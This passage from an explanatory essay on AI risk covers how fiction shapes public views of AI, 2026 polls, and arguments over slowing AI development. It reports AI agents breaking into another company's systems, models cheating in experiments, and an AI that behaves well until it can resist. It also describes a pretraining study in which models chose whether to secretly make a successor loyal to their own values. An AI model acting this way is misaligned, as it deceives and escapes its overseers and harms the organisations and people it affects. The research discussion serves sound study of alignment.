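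Words and pictures had more effect together than separately. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the frightening sentence and saw the film machines, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw Alexa and Siri.

The team assigned the sentences and pictures at random, so these differences are evidence of a causal effect. They don't measure the effect of decades of films. Most American adults had probably seen the Terminator many times before the experiment, so they may have learned nothing from one more picture of it.

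Surveys of people's viewing habits can cover longer periods, but they don't show whether viewing shapes beliefs. The University of Delaware reports that 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who never watched it. People who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction, which could hide any fear that it causes. Brewer and colleagues suggest that science fiction, news and conversation may reinforce one another, so the effect of a film could depend on what else people read and hear.

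#### Articles about catastrophe

Non-fiction can have a larger effect, at least for about an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards the readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed readers' views about people losing control of AI.

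This part of the study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that some readers gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could account for part of the change in those answers. The question about society was the same both times, and the evidence that answers to it changed was much stronger.

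The main part of the study did have comparison groups. Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, some of which described the software in human terms and some of which didn't. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think", while the other referred to their mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on almost every subject. An article's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether its language makes AI sound human, though years of reading such language might have an effect that one session didn't.

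Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe didn't make people less worried about present harms such as bias, which already worried them much more than extinction did. This is good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract the public. Richards and colleagues claimed instead that such warnings take up the limited time of governments and researchers, which experiments on people reading headlines can't settle.

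#### How people use the stories

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, 30 before ChatGPT came out and 30 afterwards. When the interviewers asked them to describe a very bad future with AI, many students thought first of the Terminator, and about a third used a film as shorthand, including one who just said "Like the Matrix!"

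The students rarely treated these films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might happen. When the interviewers asked them to describe a very good future, they mentioned better healthcare or safer work but struggled to add detail, and few could think of a film to help them. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so people evidently pick up its plots without seeking them out. Interviews with 60 students can show how people reason, but not how common this reasoning is or whether the films caused it.

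### The "science fiction" objection

Critics often call worries about extinction from AI speculative. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article about risk, cites a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and a *Washington Post* article that dismissed existential risk as purely hypothetical. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Any new kind of disaster is hypothetical until it first happens.

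Resemblance to fiction is a weak reason to dismiss a danger. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release the energy needed for such a bomb. Wells also wrote about a Martian invasion and a time machine. Novelists choose plots that make good stories, whether or not the events are possible.

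The objection is reasonable when all someone knows about a scenario is that it came from a film, because most of what science fiction writers imagine never happens. But people know much more than that about AI, including that models have learned to cheat in experiments and that agents have broken into another company's systems. Whether that evidence is strong enough does not depend on whether a film told a similar story.

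#### When a vivid story seems likely

People make the opposite mistake when they think a scenario is likely because they can picture it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario can't happen unless the first one does.

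Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* is therefore almost certainly wrong in some respects, as its authors would accept. The general outcome could still be likely, because many other stories could end the same way. Similarly, a beginner playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing.

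### How fiction misleads in both directions

Films can exaggerate the danger by making it seem that any sufficiently clever machine will become conscious and hate people. A person who expects this may fear a harmless program that talks like a human. They may also pay too little attention to dull software that denies people loans or exposes their medical records.

Fiction can also make the danger seem smaller than it is. A film needs a contest, so the machine has to be beatable. In the Terminator films, Skynet has nuclear weapons and a factory for killer robots, yet it loses to guerrillas. A superintelligent system that planned well and won within hours would leave little room for a plot. Audiences therefore rarely see the outcome that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, in which people get no second chance.

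Machines in films are also easy to recognise as enemies because they have red eyes or sinister voices and often explain their plans. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, neither company knew at first what the agents were doing, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist would look like a very good product. People who expect the threat to be a robot army might give such a system access to their money, factories and power stations.

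Hopeful stories can mislead too. Asimov's robots may leave readers thinking that engineers could make AI safe by writing a few good rules, and Commander Data may give viewers the idea that an intelligent machine will naturally come to value human life.

### Whether stories about hostile AI could make AI hostile

Fiction might also affect AI models themselves. In pre-training, a model learns to continue human writing, which includes *The Terminator*, research papers about deceptive AI and many online arguments about both. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI, it may behave like the AIs in that writing. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

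Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models differed mainly in what they read about AI:

- One read ordinary text, mostly from the web.
- One read the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL.
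- One read the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents in which AI systems misbehaved.
- One read the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents in which AI systems faced similar temptations and behaved well.

Other AI models wrote the extra documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to design its successor and could either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The team wrote extra training documents about the situations drawn from articles and similar sources, but not about those drawn from textbooks, so the textbook questions tested whether what the models learned carried over to new cases.

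| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples raised the figure by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the others.

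A model that picked at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to that, so they don't show that either model preferred to misbehave, though strong preferences on particular questions could average out to near 50%. The results are much better evidence that stories about good AI help than that stories about bad AI do harm.

Some of the benefit lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pre-trained only on ordinary text then made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples. The model with extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can correct a fault more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it. But some of the harm lasted when the team added bad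 examples only near the end of pre-training.

The experiment can't show how much Hollywood matters, because the filter removed factual writing about AI as well as fiction. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones and had no reinforcement learning, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting as an agent.

Even if the hypothesis is right, people don't need to stop writing about dangerous AI. Adding good examples worked much better than removing the discussion, and adding them only in the last 1% of pre-training gave most of the benefit. It reduced the models' average score on ordinary tests of ability by only about two percentage points. Better stories also wouldn't remove the reason for concern about shutdown, since the coffee robot could work out that it should stay on without having read about HAL.

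### What the public thought in 2025 and 2026

In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares that poll with others, including a Reuters poll and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

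| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 43% said companies should slow development, 12% stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | 55% said slowing down would be good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 47% said slow down, 30% stop, until people can evaluate safety |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% said too fast |
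| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% said too quickly |

The gap between CBS's 55% and Quinnipiac's 77% is probably due largely to the questions' wording. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" AI and offered a reason to wait, while CBS asked only about speed.

Most respondents to the CBS poll also worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. If films were the main source of people's fears, more respondents would probably have chosen autonomous agents.

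#### Fiction, news or experience

None of these polls shows what caused people's opinions, so we don't know how much of the fear comes from fiction, but changes over time provide some clues. *The Terminator* has been around for more than 40 years, so it could help explain why people are worried but not why their worry rises or falls within months.

In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, which ranked AI fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. YouGov put the figure at 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, a rise only slightly larger than chance would explain in polls of about 1,100 people.

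News is a better explanation for such changes, and there was a lot of it in 2026. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to a record 39% in September, but that rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, despite the alarming news in between.

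Politics seems to affect how people react to news about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups grew up with the same films and could read about the same incidents. But President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats attacked him for resisting regulation, so some people may have adopted their party's view of AI.

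People who use AI regularly tend to view it more favourably. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad. These users made up 32% of the sample. Across the whole sample, 26% expected a good effect and 47% a bad one, which implies that about 14% of people who used AI less often or never expected a good effect and about 56% a bad one. Using AI may reassure people, but people who already like it are also more likely to use it.

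Familiarity doesn't remove every worry. CBS News found in May 2026 that younger Americans, who use AI more, were less likely than older ones to expect it to reduce the number of jobs, but most of them still expected this. The share of all adults who expect fewer jobs over the next two decades rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People can reach that conclusion from their own work or the news without any help from killer robots, though it is also the fear of obsolescence in *R.U.R.*

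*Conditional Values* (2026) compared many possible predictors of people's opinions of AI across countries, and the most consistent was whether they thought science and technology were beneficial in general. This could also explain why Americans who watch the most science fiction are keener on AI, since people who like technology may enjoy films about it even when the machines are the villains.

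## Whether to slow AI development while the dispute is open

Most Americans polled in September 2026 said AI was developing too fast, and by then many of the people building it agreed. Some wanted governments to hold back superintelligent AI for a decade or more, while others wanted only the ability to slow down if necessary.

### The warnings of 2026

In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, Quartz (2026) reported. They thought AI might soon be able to design its own successors.

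Employees of competing AI companies made a similar request on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated research could speed up AI development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of development.

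The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Each company fears that slowing down alone would help less cautious rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training on their own, but only for weeks.

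Also in July, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would develop AI gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so outsiders could check their work, according to Axios' *First look*.

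*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that even under this plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan may need a longer delay than its title suggests, because the group now expects AI to automate AI research in 2027.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). He left two months before his shares would have vested (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*),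 so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). These are informed personal judgements, and outsiders can't check the basis for them.

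In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Earlier in the year he had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him.

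### Four policies and what they assume

People often use "slowing down" for several policies that rest on different views of the problem.

| Policy | What would happen | What its supporters need to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Governments prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI until there is strong evidence that it would be safe | Today's methods would probably lead to catastrophe, and a little more time wouldn't fix them |
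| Pause | Developers stop training more capable models for a set time, or until they meet a condition | The danger is close, and limited extra time would reduce it |
| Coordinated pacing | Companies keep improving their models, within shared limits on speed | Engineering can make AI safe, but not at the pace set by competition |
| Continued development with safeguards | Companies go as fast as they choose while testing, monitoring and containing their models | Safety work can keep up, and people can recover from failures |

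*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how a ban might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used to train a model, restrict dangerous research, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using current AI.

Amodei's plan for pacing AI development is the most detailed. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed itself to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would also include a speed limit to prevent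 full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Pacing makes sense only if the extra time would be enough. Amodei thinks that a year or two of alignment work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A supporter of a ban could accept everything Amodei says about the incidents of 2026 and still think that two years is far too short.

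Continued development is easier to support for people who expect superintelligence to be distant, or who think, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that society can build enough resilience to cope with AI's failures. It is harder to support for people who believe humanity might not recover from the first serious failure.

### The case against slowing

#### Competition with China

The day after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He answered that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen.

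Competition is a strong argument against a long pause by one country. If America is six months ahead and stops for two years, China can catch up and then spend 18 months building its own lead. But competition is a much weaker argument against a slowdown that both countries can verify. The argument also assumes that the winner would control what it built. If nobody can align superintelligent AI, reaching it first gives a country no advantage.

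#### Enforcement

An agreement to slow AI development would need to be hard to cheat on. Large training runs need big data centres, which inspectors could visit, but a small team working on better algorithms is much harder to find. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that at first required 32 times the legal limit could be reached within the limit after five years. The limit would have to keep falling, or the agreement would have to cover research too, which would mean monitoring scientists.

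If companies kept improving chips and algorithms during a pause, they could make a sudden leap when it ended. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this among many ways a pause could backfire. Pausing too early might also discredit the people who called for it and make a later pause harder to arrange.

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

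#### Power

Governments might exempt military projects from a pause, which would move the work to places with less public oversight. Bostrom adds that a strong enforcement system could become a tool of oppression. These are serious dangers, but a race could also concentrate power by leaving one company or government with a technology that nobody else can match. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown partly so that several countries and companies can advance together.

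#### Lost benefits

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If superintelligent AI would bring cures, delaying it would mean that many other families lose someone who could have been saved. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day.

### What the US government has done

The Trump administration opposes a general slowdown but has intervened in particular releases. Nolan reports that in the summer Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. In August the government began voluntary security reviews of advanced models before release. None of these measures would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the more capable of the two models involved and never intended to.

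The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September also covers what happens inside companies, including independent audits and protection against AI unintentionally gaining access to systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. But the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and at the same meeting Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

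The accord therefore allows development to continue with safeguards. Audits could reveal that a company is moving too fast, but they can't make it slow down.

The administration has also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is much easier to agree on than limits on training, because it doesn't require either side to give anything up.

### How much safety would justify a year's delay?

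A simple calculation can compare the lives lost by waiting with the lives saved by making AI safer. Suppose that superintelligent AI would immediately end all deaths, from every cause. This is extremely generous to the case for haste. Each year of delay would then cost about 60 million lives, while extinction would kill the 8.3 billion people now alive. The two are equal when a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by:

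60 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

If a year of safety work would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, waiting saves 83 million lives on average and costs 60 million. If it would lower the risk only to 9.5%, waiting saves about 42 million and isn't worth the cost. (The true threshold is slightly lower, because launching early saves the 60 million only if the launch goes well.)

For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, a year's delay is worthwhile only if that year's work removes about 7% of the risk. For someone who puts it at 5%, the work has to remove about 14%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussions put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. If all of that were extinction risk, removing it completely would save 10 million lives on average, so on these assumptions they shouldn't accept even a year's delay.

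#### Changing the assumptions

If the benefits of superintelligent AI arrive slowly, that reduces the harm from delaying it less than one might expect. Suppose drug trials and hospital building mean that deaths end ten years after superintelligent AI arrives. Launching a year later moves that date from year 10 to year 11, and about 60 million more people die. The delay causes fewer deaths only if some of the work can go ahead during the pause. If scientists using today's AI could do half a year's worth of it, the number would fall to 30 million.

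The benefits might also be smaller. If AI gave everyone ten more years of life instead of ending death, a year's delay would deprive 60 million people of ten years each, or 600 million years of life in total. If the average person would otherwise have 50 years left, including the extra ten, extinction would destroy 415 billion years of life. The threshold would then fall to 0.14 percentage points.

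Counting future generations lowers the threshold further, because extinction would also prevent their lives. If 100 billion people would otherwise live in the coming centuries, the threshold is about 0.06 percentage points.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| All deaths end at once | 0.7 percentage points |
| Half the work towards the benefits continues during the delay | 0.36 |
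| AI adds ten years to each life | 0.14 |
| All deaths end at once, but 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 |

Delay meets none of these thresholds if it doesn't make AI safer. Waiting would then lose lives for no benefit, and would lose more if it let a more reckless developer take the lead. Suppose a year's delay has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by two percentage points, a 25% chance of leaving it unchanged and a 25% chance of raising it by two points. The average cut is half a point, which is too small under the first assumption but large enough under the other three.

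The thresholds are low enough that the argument depends mostly on whether a delay would reduce the risk. If Amodei is roughly right about what a year or two could achieve, anyone who puts the risk at several per cent should favour waiting. Someone who thinks a slowdown would mainly help less careful developers should oppose it, even if they put the risk at 50%.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

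Bostrom reaches a more hurried conclusion by considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, they might live about 1,400 years, because everyone would have the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately, with a risk x of killing everyone, increases average life expectancy if:

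(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But the calculation compares launching now with never launching, and most people who want to slow down would accept superintelligence later if it were safer.

His next model allows for waiting. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is:

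t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once. Putting Bostrom's death rates into the formula gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. The longest wait is in the middle of the bottom row. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during a wait that barely lowers the risk, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

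These waits are probably too short. The formula gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but implies about 208 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, using the real death rate of about 0.7% changes the formula's result from launching now to waiting about five years.

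In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Amodei similarly argues that when people called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are already advanced enough to make the extra time valuable.

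Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, *Full speed ahead*). Bostrom does not present it as his final view. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the paper leaves out other important factors, including how the timing looks to someone who wants to minimise existential risk. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, even very long delays could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely.

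Counting future generations doesn't justify unlimited delay, though, because other dangers build up while people wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs those dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

A short pause at the right moment would also take preparation. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it couldn't pause for long without their agreement. Before a pause began, governments would need ways to inspect data centres and verify limits. If AI automates its own research in 2027, they have little time to develop them. This is a reason to build the tools that the July signatories asked for, even for people who don't yet want to use them.
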